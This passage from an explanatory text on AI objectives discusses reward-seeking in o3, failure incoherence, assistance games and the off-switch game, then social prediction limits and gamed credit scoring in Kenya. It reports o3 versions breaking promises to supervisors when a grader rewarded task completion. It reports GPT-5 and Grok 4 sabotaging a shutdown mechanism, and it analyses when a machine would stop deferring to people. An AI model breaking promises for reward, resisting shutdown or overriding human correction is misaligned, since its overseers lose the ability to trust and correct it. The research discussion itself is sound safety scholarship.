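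Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, set the two against each other. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning, without safety training, and made two copies of each. One copy trained on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing tasks and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. For the other copy, the documents reversed these preferences. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then could not finish its task without it. The table gives the share of runs in which it broke the promise:

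| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke the promise less often when the grader rewarded honesty. A model trying only to finish tasks would have broken it about equally often in both copies. A model that followed the leadership would have broken it more often when the grader rewarded honesty, because in those documents the leadership wanted the task done. In tests of coding style, the grader's influence also tended to grow during training, while the influence of other authorities changed comparatively little.

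This is much better evidence than reward hacking alone. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) note that a model could learn to skip difficult tests out of habit, without reasoning about reward. They also describe a late version of o3 that was asked for a random odd number. A stray block of text indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers, and the model returned 4. That comes close to meeting Turner's test, since the model gave up the task for the reward, but it is a single example chosen for illustration.

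The study does not establish that o3 valued reward for its own sake, because its measure would give the same result for a model that sought the grader's approval as a means to something else. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that a model might aim at something close to reward, such as being deployed. Turner still expects ordinary training not to produce models that mainly pursue reward, but now considers such models more likely than in 2022, partly because language models know what reward is before reinforcement learning begins. The narrower finding that a model may keep a promise only while it believes the grader rewards keeping it is still worrying for anyone relying on an agent.

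### Systematic and incoherent failures

A model that consistently pursues the wrong thing is dangerous in a different way from one that fails unpredictably. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, measured how much of each kind of failure models show. They gave models the same question many times and split the error into two parts:

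$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers scatter around their average. Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. Suppose the right answer is 100. A model that answers 120, 120, 118 and 122 has a squared bias of 400 and a variance of 2, so its incoherence is 0.5 per cent. A model that answers 80, 120, 95 and 125 has a squared bias of 25 and a variance of 337.5, so its incoherence is 93 per cent.

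The longer models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors were. Harder questions take longer, but difficulty didn't fully explain the pattern. When Hägele and colleagues split the answers to each question at the median length, the longer half was more incoherent and about equally accurate. Larger models in the Qwen3 family were more coherent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though that trend was noisy. Since incoherence is a share of the error, it can rise while a model makes fewer mistakes of both kinds.

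Hägele and colleagues expect advanced AI to fail more through something like industrial accidents than through steady pursuit of a wrong goal. However, their main tests used multiple-choice questions and programs with unit tests, where they believe the objective was specified well. They warn that a badly specified objective could make systematic error dominate as models improve, because a more capable model gets closer to the objective it was given. The boat agent's circling and Astra's use of an engine in all 20 games were systematic in this sense.

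The agents in *BAITBENCH* were less consistent, sometimes taking a shortcut and sometimes ignoring it on tasks with the same structure. Averaging several attempts reduces this variance, as Hägele and colleagues confirmed on science questions. But people who run several agents often keep the result with the highest score. If each run has an even chance of using a shortcut, there is a 97 per cent chance that at least one of five independent runs will use it. That run will probably have the best visible score, so people can end up usually keeping a result that came from a shortcut, even though only half of all runs use one.

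## Machines that are uncertain about what people want

GPT-6 Astra could not have been certain whether a test of "your ability" at chess allowed it to use an engine, but it could score only by winning, so it had nothing to gain by asking. Russell wants to build machines that would gain by asking. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, list the three principles behind his proposal: the machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible, it is initially uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them. Russell's definition of behaviour includes requests, permissions and even inaction.

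### Assistance games

An assistance game puts these principles into mathematics. A person and a machine act in the same world and share one reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ). It depends on the situation s, the person's action a_H, the machine's action a_R, and θ, a description of what the person wants. Only the person knows θ. The machine starts with a probability for each possible θ and revises these probabilities as it watches the person act. Both aim for the highest expected total,

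$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1} R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right]$$

where t counts the steps and γ, a number no greater than 1, can make later rewards count for less.

In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who helped develop the theory of assistance games, contrasts them with copying people. A robot that watches someone's morning routine, infers the reward behind it and pursues that reward for itself will end up trying to drink coffee. In an assistance game, the robot would have the coffee ready while the person washes. The person also knows that the robot is watching and may act differently to teach it.

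Russell adds that such a machine will generally avoid changing anything whose value to people it doesn't know. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell similarly proposed holding fixed the features that an incomplete proxy omits, but here nobody has to list them. The machine must still represent a feature before it can be uncertain about its value, so a feature nobody has thought of could still be missing.

### The off-switch game

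*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a very small assistance game to examine whether a machine would let a person switch it off. The machine has a plan, and it can carry it out immediately without consulting the person, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait for the person to either approve it or switch the machine off.

Suppose the machine estimates that the plan will gain the person 10 with probability 0.9 and lose them 20 with probability 0.1. Acting at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7, and switching off is worth 0. A person who never errs would approve the plan if it is good and stop it if it is bad, so deferring is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. The extra 2 is the expected loss that the person prevents. The machine's only aim is to benefit the person, so it does better by letting such a person stop it.

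Now let the person give the wrong answer at rate e, whether the plan is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

$$0.9 \times 10 \times (1-e) \;-\; 0.1 \times 20 \times e \;=\; 9 - 11e$$

This drops below 7 once e exceeds 2/11, or about 0.18, and from then on the machine prefers to act without asking. More generally, let G be the possible gain times its probability and L the possible loss times its probability, with G larger than L. Acting is worth G − L and deferring is worth G − (G + L)e, so the machine defers as long as

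$$e < \frac{L}{G+L}$$

The machine has reason to defer in this game only if it is uncertain about its plan and the answer it receives depends on whether the plan is good. A machine that is certain its plan is worth 7, as in the standard model, gains nothing by asking a perfect judge and loses by asking anyone worse. A machine also has no reason to accept a shutdown unrelated to the plan, such as one caused by a lightning strike. If lightning stopped it half the time, waiting would be worth only 3.5.

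### Errors, wrong beliefs and changing wants

Of the 11e lost to errors, 9e comes from good plans that the person wrongly stops. So when a machine is fairly sure of its plan, the main drawback of asking is that a fallible person may cancel something useful. Sometimes the machine is right not to ask. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not show the toddler a big red off switch.

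A single error rate is probably too pessimistic for adults, who make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a person who approves a plan worth U with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-U/\beta}}$$

where e is now the base of natural logarithms and a larger β means more random answers. With β at 5, the person wrongly stops the good plan 12 per cent of the time but approves the bad one only 2 per cent of the time. Deferring is then worth 7.9, still more than acting.

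The incentive to defer also shrinks as the machine learns. The next table keeps the gain at 10 and the loss at 20 and changes only the machine's confidence:

| Belief that the plan is good | Acting | Deferring to a perfect judge | Error rate at which the machine stops asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7.00 | 9.00 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.70 | 9.90 | 2% |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |

MIRI has objected to the whole approach on the grounds that once the machine has learned all it can from people, it gains nothing more from their answers. MIRI calls this the problem of fully updated deference. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the objection with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour and is unsure only which colour that is. The AI might ask people many questions, but it would not ask whether they want paperclips.

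Defenders reply that a machine that had really learned what people want would do no harm by overruling a mistaken order, and that requiring it to defer after that point would mean asking it to act against the people it serves. This is true of such a machine, but one that was confident and wrong about what people want would also stop deferring, and people could not easily tell which of the two they had built. The best time to check is earlier, while the machine still lets people inspect and correct what it has learned.

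A machine that is overconfident in its plans can do much worse by acting on them than by asking people first. Suppose a good plan is worth 10, a bad one is worth −20, and people misjudge 5 per cent of plans. If the machine assigns a 99 per cent probability to each plan being good, it calculates that asking would lower the expected value by about 0.3 per plan, so it acts without asking. If half the plans are in fact bad, acting is worth −5 per plan on average, while asking would have been worth 4.25.

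*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) argues that a machine uncertain about what people want may still not defer to them, because people make mistakes. In its main example, a machine is unsure how much a hotel booking is worth to its user, with all values between −10 and 90 equally likely. Booking outright has an expected value of 40, and asking a user who never errs has an expected value of 40.5, so the machine will book without asking if it expects the user to err more than about 1.2 per cent of the time. People mishear, lie and deceive themselves, and a machine with a realistic view of them will allow for this. Whether it defers then depends on its prior, the probabilities it starts with. The off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from having to specify human preferences correctly, but specifying the right prior over those preferences may be just as hard.

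Neth also distinguishes listening from obeying. In the first example, if people err a quarter of the time, a plan they have rejected still has a 75 per cent chance of being good and is worth 2.5 on average. A machine free to ignore the answer would listen and then go ahead with the plan anyway.

Uncertainty about what people want doesn't guarantee that a machine will listen to them. The theorem that free information never makes a decision worse in expectation applies to agents that maximise expected utility and are certain they will update their beliefs correctly. A machine that gives extra weight to worst cases may refuse information because it could be misleading. Neth doubts that real machines will be certain of their own updating, partly because exact updating is NP-hard. NP-hardness doesn't mean that updating usually fails, but if a machine has any doubt that it will update correctly,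 there is some situation in which the theorem doesn't hold.

These arguments refute the claim that uncertain machines will always defer, but they are less informative about how often deference would fail. Neth thinks the probability is substantial, because misleading signals are common, and points out that one failure could be irreversible. That is a good reason not to rely on uncertainty alone, though uncertain machines could still be much easier to correct than machines with fixed objectives.

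Designers could try to keep the machine permanently unsure of what people want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a machine that is less confident than its evidence warrants chooses worse plans, and that this loss in performance grows with the number of plans it can choose from. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that giving the person more information can make the machine defer to them less when each knows things the other doesn't.

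People's preferences also change, but the simplest assistance games treat them (θ) as fixed. Russell asks whether a machine in 2022 should serve the person of 2022, the person of 2035 or some average of the two. Changing preferences help keep the machine deferential. If there is a 5 per cent chance each year that a plan someone liked has become one they would hate, the machine cannot stay more than 95 per cent sure without asking again. But the machine can also change preferences itself, and Russell worries that it might gradually mould people into wanting what is easy to provide. An objective that rewards satisfied preferences does not by itself rule this out.

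Benavoli and colleagues propose a machine that gives shutdown instructions lexical priority, meaning that no amount of success at its task could outweigh disobeying one. The person's error rate would then no longer affect whether the machine obeys. However, a car built this way would also obey the toddler unless someone had decided in advance whose instructions count. Benavoli and colleagues also acknowledge that this kind of priority is hard to learn from data about preferences.

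Language models from 2025 did not reliably allow themselves to be shut down. Benavoli and colleagues describe an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which a model working through several tasks was warned that it would be shut down when it started the next one. Some models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown mechanism and carried on. Most resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message, even though the system prompt contains the developer's instructions and is meant to take precedence.

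### A test in Minecraft

Researchers had previously solved assistance games only in tiny worlds, usually with fewer than twenty possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (*AssistanceZero*, 2025) built a game with more than 10^400 possible goals. A person and an assistant work together on a house in a version of Minecraft, on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks. The person sees the finished house as a transparent blueprint, and the assistant has to infer the design from what the person builds. Together they gain a point for each block they place or remove correctly and lose a point for each one they place or remove incorrectly.

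The assistant needed a simulated partner to train with, so Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 building sessions by five people. After three minutes, the real people had finished 25 per cent of the house. A simulated person that simply maximised the score had finished 79 per cent, and one that only imitated the recordings had finished 9 per cent. One that combined imitation with planning had finished 26 per cent, and they used this partner for the main comparison.

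Ordinary reinforcement learning failed because most of the assistant's early guesses about where blocks belonged were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. When Laidlaw and colleagues rewarded it only for its own blocks, it did slightly more, but they warn that this reward could be dangerous because the assistant might gain by stopping the person from building.

AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, the system that learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level. One part of its neural network predicts which block belongs in each place, and another predicts what the person will do next. A tree search uses both predictions to plan. Laidlaw and colleagues compared it with an assistant that predicts the person's next action, much as autocomplete does, and with a version of that assistant that they trained further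 to imitate a human expert. All of them worked on houses that they had not seen in training:

| Simulated person works with | House completed | Person's actions | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Autocomplete assistant | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitation of an expert | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Real people then built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the imitation assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert, in random order. They rated the helpfulness of the imitation assistant at 1.7 on a five-point scale, AssistanceZero at 3.1 and the expert at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. AssistanceZero had learned to respond to corrections. If it built a wall too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks,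 it removed the rest.

The AssistanceZero experiment is good evidence that a machine can make useful decisions based on its uncertainty over a very large number of possible goals. The comparison with imitation is less even than it looks, because the imitation assistant learned how to help from only nine sessions with an expert, whereas AssistanceZero could practise helping in simulation. The experiment also does not address the hardest objections, because each person had one fixed goal and could see it, and the assistant had no off switch to disable.

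Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in a similar way. One model would play a user with a hidden task, and another would judge at the end of the conversation whether the assistant had completed it. Training over whole conversations would give the assistant a stronger reason to ask clarifying questions than training on single replies does. But the judge would be a learned measure of success, so optimising against it could bring back the errors of reward models.

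### When many people want different things

If two players had wanted different houses on the same plot, the assistant could have learned both blueprints perfectly and still not known which one to build. One answer is to add up everyone's preferences, which requires a common scale for how much each person cares. Russell also asks how much weight a machine should give to the preferences of evil people, or to a person's wish to be better off than their neighbours.

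Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that even a machine that knew everyone's well-being exactly would run into trouble. The argument draws on population ethics, the part of philosophy that compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. Eckersley takes one theorem from the philosopher Arrhenius, which says that no ranking of outcomes can satisfy four plausible principles at once. The numbers here are invented, with anything above zero meaning a life worth living:

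| World | Who lives in it | What a principle says about it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 people at 100 | |
| B | Those 1,000 people at 101, and a million others at 1 | At least as good as A: everyone in A gains, and the added lives are worth living |
| C | 1,001,000 people at 2 | At least as good as B: it is equal, and a million people gain |
| D | 1,001,000 people at 3 | Better than C: just as many people, all better off |

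The fourth principle is that some population with excellent lives is at least as good as any population, however large, whose lives are barely worth living. Call the population with excellent lives A. Then A is at least as good as D, which is better than C, which is at least as good as B, which is at least as good as A. So A would have to be better than itself. If a million people were too few for the step from B to C, a larger number would be enough.

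Numerical scores cannot produce a circular ranking, so every objective function violates at least one of the principles. Learning the function from people doesn't help, because they hold the same conflicting principles. Some philosophers reject one of these principles, but Eckersley considers it irresponsible to build that choice into powerful systems while there is no agreement on which one to reject.

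Few systems will choose between worlds like these, and the bus software certainly won't. A ranking of its eleven timetables need not contain such a circle. Eckersley replies that weapons, sentencing tools and the systems that ration medical care already trade lives and well-being against each other, and that many small decisions can add up to a violation nobody intended. The argument is strongest for systems with a wide range of options, because they are more likely to face every comparison in the chain.

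Eckersley's alternative is an objective that leaves some pairs unranked (a partial order). At least two links in the circle must then be unranked, because if only A and D were unranked, the other three links would still imply that D is better than A.

A machine could also assign probabilities to different complete rankings. Every complete ranking breaks at least one of the n links in a circle, so the probabilities of breaking each link must add up to at least 1, and at least one of them must be 1/n or more. With four links, at least one of the four principles must have a 25 per cent or greater chance of being violated. The machine could then act when one option is clearly the most likely to be best, and ask for supervision when the margin is small.

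Eckersley conjectures that powerful machines with uncertain objectives will not try to disempower people unless those people probably threaten a wide range of objectives. This is plausible but unproven. The off-switch game is a reason to doubt it, because a machine in that game can be uncertain about what a person wants and still bypass them.

### Choices that people cannot rank

A person can know everything about two options and still find neither better. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of allocating donated livers. Sharing them over a larger area gives the sickest patients a fairer chance but means longer transport and more risk to the organ. More data about the consequences would not settle how many extra deaths are acceptable in exchange for fairness.

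When people can't rank two options, the options may be equally good, or they may be incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equal either. Improving one option slightly is a way to test which. If the two had been equally good, the improved one would now be better than the other, so if people still can't rank them, the options are incommensurable.

Benavoli and colleagues prove that people who have to choose between incomparable options, as sometimes happens when they judge answers for a reward model, will look irrational to the machine because they may choose differently next time. This can make the machine defer to them less. Suppose a person never errs on pairs of options they can rank but flips a coin on the 40 per cent they can't. A machine that assumes they can rank every pair would put their error rate at about 20 per cent, just above the 18 per cent at which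 the machine in the first example stops asking. Letting people answer "I can't compare these" would avoid part of the problem, although Wang doubts that most people can reliably tell incomparability from indifference or lack of information.

### What "optimal" can mean without a full ranking

An optimum, as defined for the bus timetable, is at least as good as every other allowed option. When some options are not ranked against each other, there may be no such option. A weaker standard still works, requiring only that no allowed option is better than the chosen one. If several options meet this standard, the machine's result is a shortlist.

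Wang suggests scoring each option under several acceptable weightings and ranking a pair only when all the weightings agree. Take four invented policies for sharing livers, with points for efficiency and fairness, and suppose that people accept any weight on fairness from 0.4 to 0.6:

| Policy | Efficiency | Fairness | Score, fairness weight 0.4 | Score, fairness weight 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
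| P | 8.0 | 4 | 6.40 | 5.60 |
| P, slightly improved | 8.2 | 4 | 6.52 | 5.68 |
| Q | 4.0 | 8 | 5.60 | 6.40 |
| R | 9.0 | 1 | 5.80 | 4.20 |

P and Q are unranked because each beats the other under one of the two weightings, and improving P slightly doesn't change that. The improved P beats R under both weightings and every one in between, so R drops out, leaving Q and the improved P on the shortlist. The more common method, Pareto optimisation, removes an option only if another is at least as good on every measure and better on one. It would keep R because R has the highest efficiency.

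The shortlist depends on which weights count as acceptable. If people allowed every weight from 0 to 1, R would return to the shortlist. A group whose members disagree widely may therefore rule out very few options. A narrow range of weights settles more cases, but does so by excluding some people's views.

A machine also has to be consistent over time. It might swap an improved version of P for Q, since neither is better, and later swap Q for the original P for the same reason. It would then hold something worse than it started with, although no single swap was a mistake. The machine could prevent this by remembering what it has given up and refusing anything worse.

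Someone or something still has to choose from the shortlist. A coin toss is fine for choosing between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona, another of Wang's examples, but few patients would accept a coin toss to decide between two policies for allocating livers. Those policies can wait for a public decision, but a car in traffic cannot leave every hard choice to its passenger, so its developers have to fix a weighting beforehand, even if several others would be just as acceptable.

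## Predicting how families' lives turn out

In social services, people often agree on what they want but lack the facts, whereas choosing between two liver policies is hard even when everyone knows what each would do. For example, a city council that can offer a support programme to a tenth of its families might want to choose those who will be in greatest need in six years. A computer could sort the families by future need in a fraction of a second if that need were known. Nobody knows it, so the council has to sort them by predicted need.

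### The Fragile Families Challenge

In 2017, 160 teams of researchers competed to make predictions of this kind. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports the results. The data came from a long-running study of children born in large American cities around 2000. Interviewers had questioned parents, teachers and, at age nine, the children. They had also tested the children at home. The organisers gave the teams 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families.

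The teams used these records, which stopped at age nine, to predict six outcomes at age 15. They could see the outcomes for half of the families and train their models on them. The organisers kept back the other half and used most of it for the final scoring:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y - \hat y)^2}{\sum (y - \bar y)^2}$$

Here y is a family's outcome, ŷ is the prediction, and ȳ is the average outcome in the training data. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that predicts ȳ for every family scores 0.

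| Outcome at age 15 | Best R² |
|---|---|
| Material hardship in the household | 0.23 |
| Child's school grades | 0.19 |
| Child's grit (perseverance) | 0.06 |
| Eviction | 0.05 |
| Main carer took part in job training | 0.05 |
| Main carer lost a job | 0.03 |

With an R² of 0.19, the model's typical error in predicting grades is only 10 per cent smaller than if it had predicted the average grade for every child.

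The organisers also built a simple model with four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the child's birth, and the outcome or a close proxy for it measured when the child was nine. It did only slightly worse than the best entries and beat many of the others. For job training, the simple model had an R² of 0.049, against 0.050 for the best of the 160 teams, according to a re-analysis in *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach for quantifying*.

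The teams used very different methods, but their predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes, and combining them did not substantially improve accuracy. Salganik and colleagues found that the size of an error depended much more on the family than on the method. Every team did badly on the same few families, often ones with unusual outcomes, such as an eviction.

### What weak prediction costs

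Suppose that families' needs follow a normal distribution, and so do the council's predictions. If it gives its places to the tenth of families with the highest predicted need, their average need, in standard deviations above the mean, is

$$1.755 \times \sqrt{R^2}$$

The 1.755 is the average for the top tenth of a normal distribution, which only perfect prediction would reach.

| Variance the model explains | Average need of chosen families | Share who are really in the neediest tenth |
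|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.755 | 100% |
| 20% | 0.785 | 29% |
| 5% | 0.392 | 18% |
| 0% (a lottery) | 0 | 10% |

A model about as good as the best ones for hardship and grades would therefore achieve less than half of what perfect prediction could, and about seven in ten places would go to families outside the neediest tenth. Better optimisation software cannot help, because the families are already in the best order that the predictions allow, which means the optimality gap, as in the example of the van and its crates, is zero.

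Still, weak models are more useful than their R² suggests, because the benefit is proportional to the square root of R². A model that explains 5 per cent of the variance gets the council 22 per cent of the way from a lottery to perfect selection. A real council would probably do somewhat worse, because the Challenge teams could learn from outcomes from the same year as those they had to predict.

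The council could also pay for more places. With the 20 per cent model, doubling the places from a tenth of families to a fifth would raise the share of the neediest tenth of families who get one from 29 to 47 per cent. To reach as many with the original number of places, the model would have to explain about half of the variance, far more than any Challenge team managed. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) compares expanding capacity with improving prediction more generally and concludes that better prediction does not always matter most.

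All this assumes that future need is the right objective. If the programme helps families with moderate problems most, need is only a proxy for benefit, and predicting it more accurately could send help to families who would benefit less.

### Why the errors were so large

Sara McLanahan, one of the organisers, told Princeton SPIA (2020), the university's school of public affairs, that it was too early to know whether luck matters a great deal or social scientists had overlooked important variables. To investigate, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families. They deliberately included many children whose grades were far from what the most accurate model had predicted. They split the average squared error into two parts:

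$$E\big[(Y-\hat f(X))^2\big] = \underbrace{E\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X)\big]}_{\text{irreducible error}} + \underbrace{E\big[(\hat f(X) - E[Y \mid X])^2\big]}_{\text{learning error}}$$

X is everything on record about a family, Y is the outcome and f̂(X) is the prediction. Learning error measures how far the prediction is from the average outcome of all families who would have exactly the same records, and irreducible error measures how much those families' outcomes differ from one another. Bottou and Bousquet's three errors add up to the learning error here and leave out irreducible error, which even the best possible prediction has.

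*The unpredictability of life outcomes* (Salganik and Edin, 2024) describes two children whose grades were much lower than predicted. A girl the researchers call Bella had a happy early childhood, but after the interviews at age nine, her father died unexpectedly and her mother became depressed. Her grade average was 1.50, on a scale from 1 to 4, instead of the predicted 3.06. A boy they call Charles did well at an online school until the term in which the study recorded his grades, when he was working in the basement and often playing video games. His average was 1.75 instead of the predicted 3.15, and it recovered once his mother stopped him from working there.

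No survey at age nine could have recorded those events, but other important facts could already have been discovered. Lola did much better than predicted, perhaps because an elderly neighbour got her ready for school every morning while her mother was involved in illegal activities. The survey had not measured that kind of support. Hennessey did much worse than predicted. At nine, she had described herself as "not very close" to her mother. This was the most distant answer available, but it could not convey how badly the two got on.

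Stories like these cannot establish what caused the grades. Other children lose a parent and keep doing well, and a plausible reason is easy to find once the grades are known. Lundberg and colleagues reduced this risk by not telling the main interviewer a child's actual or predicted grades. They also found no short list of extra questions that would have greatly improved the predictions.

Irreducible error is irreducible only for a given set of records. If the survey had asked about neighbours, some of it might have disappeared. It therefore helps to separate facts that nobody recorded from outcomes that nothing measurable in advance determines:

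| Cause of error | More families | More facts about each family | Better AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few cases | Reduce it | Can make it worse | Can reduce it |
| Unmeasured facts | No effect | Reduce it | Helps only by collecting more facts, for example from case notes |
| Nothing measurable in advance determines the outcome | No effect | No effect | No effect |

Collecting more facts about each family can make the shortage of cases worse, because fewer families then share any particular combination. Even if an expert cut the list to 1,000 variables and allowed only pairs to interact, a model would have 500,500 parameters to estimate from 2,121 training families.

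A model needs fewer examples if it has already learned something about how lives go. *LifeSentence* (2026) describes life events in ordinary language and gives them to a language model, whose earlier training on huge amounts of text partly makes up for a small sample. Such methods reduce learning error, but they could not have predicted, when Bella was nine, that her father would die.

### Later attempts with more data and newer methods

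The Challenge covered only six outcomes, which might have been unusually difficult to predict. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) therefore predicted 484 outcomes from the same family study, training up to 15,160 models for each, in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*. The median R² was 0.03. For 31 per cent of the outcomes, the selected models did no better than predicting the average. The median improvement in R² over a model using a single variable was only 0.01.

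Some outcomes were much easier to predict, with an R² of 0.63 for whether the child's parents were married to each other, 0.62 for height and 0.53 for household income. These things tend to persist or develop steadily, so an earlier measurement helps a lot in predicting a later one. A child's sex and relative height at age nine predicted height at 15 as well as the full procedure did. A council would therefore find it much easier to identify families with low incomes than families who will be evicted.

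Cantrell and colleagues used standard methods and data on only about 2,100 families, so their results cannot separate the effect of having too few cases from the other causes. Results from a Dutch competition can, at least for one outcome. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes how 147 researchers tried to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some teams used a survey, and others used government records covering the whole population.

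| Data | People in the training data with known outcomes | New parents the best model identified | Predicted parents who had a child | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 987 | 66% | 91% | 0.76 |
| Government records | About 4 million | 64% | 55% | 0.59 |

The F1 score combines the two percentages, p and q, as 2pq/(p + q). The comparison favours the survey because more of its respondents had a child, which makes a high F1 easier to reach. Sivak and colleagues adjusted for this, which also increased the survey's training data to 1,688 people. The survey model then scored 0.63, still no worse than the model trained on more than 2,000 times as many people.

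The survey had asked people whether they intended to have children, and a model using that answer alone scored 0.64 before the adjustment. The government records did not include this answer, and adding more people to the data could not make up for its absence. Beyond about 100,000 people, extra cases hardly improved the predictions from the records.

To estimate the role of chance, Sivak and colleagues simulated people for whom having a child depended only on age, partnership, intentions, and luck in conception, pregnancy and contraception. Even with age, partnership and intentions known, the best possible F1 on a sample like the survey was between 0.86 and 0.94, depending on how many births resulted from failed contraception. This ceiling is probably too high, because the simulation leaves out separations, job losses and changes of mind, but better medical data might predict some of what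 it treats as luck.

An ensemble of decision trees, a much older method than language models, scored 0.59 on the government records. A language model trained further on people's life histories scored 0.57, as did a transformer (the type of network behind language models) built for life histories. Language models have improved greatly since the competition ended in October 2024, so a current one might find patterns that the others missed. But the five best models all failed to identify the same 21 per cent of new parents, which suggests that the records lacked important information about them.

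### Hurricanes and the claim that complex systems cannot be modelled

Some critics of AI think the problem is much more fundamental than missing survey questions. Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that machines will never have general intelligence because mathematical models cannot capture the behaviour of complex systems, which they say include all organisms and "all of inanimate nature".

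Landgrebe and Smith's argument depends on ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. A bet that multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal chances, is not ergodic. The average across all players grows by 5 per cent a round, but one win and one loss leave a player with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of the original sum, so a typical player loses about 5 per cent a round. Landgrebe and Smith argue that in non-ergodic systems the data a model receives in use come from a different distribution than its training data, so good results in training and testing do not guarantee good results in the future.

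Predictions can succeed without a guarantee. The bet is easy to model. After 100 rounds, the median player has 0.9^50, or about half a per cent, of the starting money. Landgrebe and Smith say the bet is simpler than real complex systems, so the weather is a fairer test.

AI models made hurricane forecasts more accurate in 2025 and 2026. Google DeepMind's model, for example, was among the best at predicting storms' paths in the 2025 Atlantic season. Landgrebe and Smith expect machines to fail when evaluators keep testing them on new data from complex systems. A hurricane season is close to such a test because nobody can train a model on storms that have not formed.

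They could answer that a hurricane forecast is only a partial model, which they accept is possible for a complex system. They could then still claim that no model can reproduce everything a complex system does, and better hurricane forecasts do not show that machines can reproduce a human mind. But this means their argument does not limit how accurate any particular prediction can be. A city deciding whether to evacuate needs to know the storm's path and strength, which a partial model can provide.

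According to *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously* in The Regulatory Review, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses the Challenge to argue against central planning and attributes the low scores to the vast number of interacting factors in a life. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the atmosphere also has a vast number of interacting parts, yet weather can be forecast days ahead.

One difference is that the same physical laws apply to every storm, so what a model learns from old storms carries over to new ones. Forecasters also receive new measurements from satellites and aircraft as a storm moves, and every few hours they issue a new prediction for the next few days. But the Challenge teams had no information about a child after age nine and had to predict six years ahead. A forecaster in their position would have to say in 2026 where hurricanes will go in 2032, and could do little better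 than give the historical average. Finally, people, unlike storms, may change their behaviour because of a prediction.

Totals are also easier to predict than individual cases. About 6 per cent of families in the Challenge's training data had faced eviction. If that rate held in a city with 10,000 similar families, and evictions were independent of one another, the council could expect about 600 evicted families, give or take 50, without knowing which families would be affected. That would be enough to set a budget, although a recession could push the number well outside that range.

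The council could try to find the individual families by predicting over a shorter period. Cantrell and colleagues note that social services often make predictions for the next few weeks or months, which leaves less time for something unexpected to happen. A council that checked on families every few months would also have heard about the death of Bella's father soon afterwards, and could have offered help without predicting it.

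## People in Kenya who adapted to a phone-based scoring rule

Loan applicants have a reason to change their behaviour to suit a lender's model, because the lender uses the predictions to decide who gets a loan. The families in the Fragile Families Challenge had no such reason, because nobody used the teams' predictions to decide who got help. Many people in developing countries have no formal credit history, so some lenders offer loans through apps that record how applicants use their phones. The lenders fit a scoring rule to past customers' phone records, looking for patterns that went with repayment. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) cites a 2018 estimate that 27 per cent of Kenyan adults had an outstanding loan of this kind.

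One fraudster used 30 SIM cards to work out which patterns of phone use led to approval, then took $30,000 from a lender in a day and disappeared. Ordinary customers adapt too. In a survey in Kenya and Tanzania, the hope of a larger loan was among the top five reasons people gave for saving in their mobile money accounts.

### How gaming can reverse a ranking

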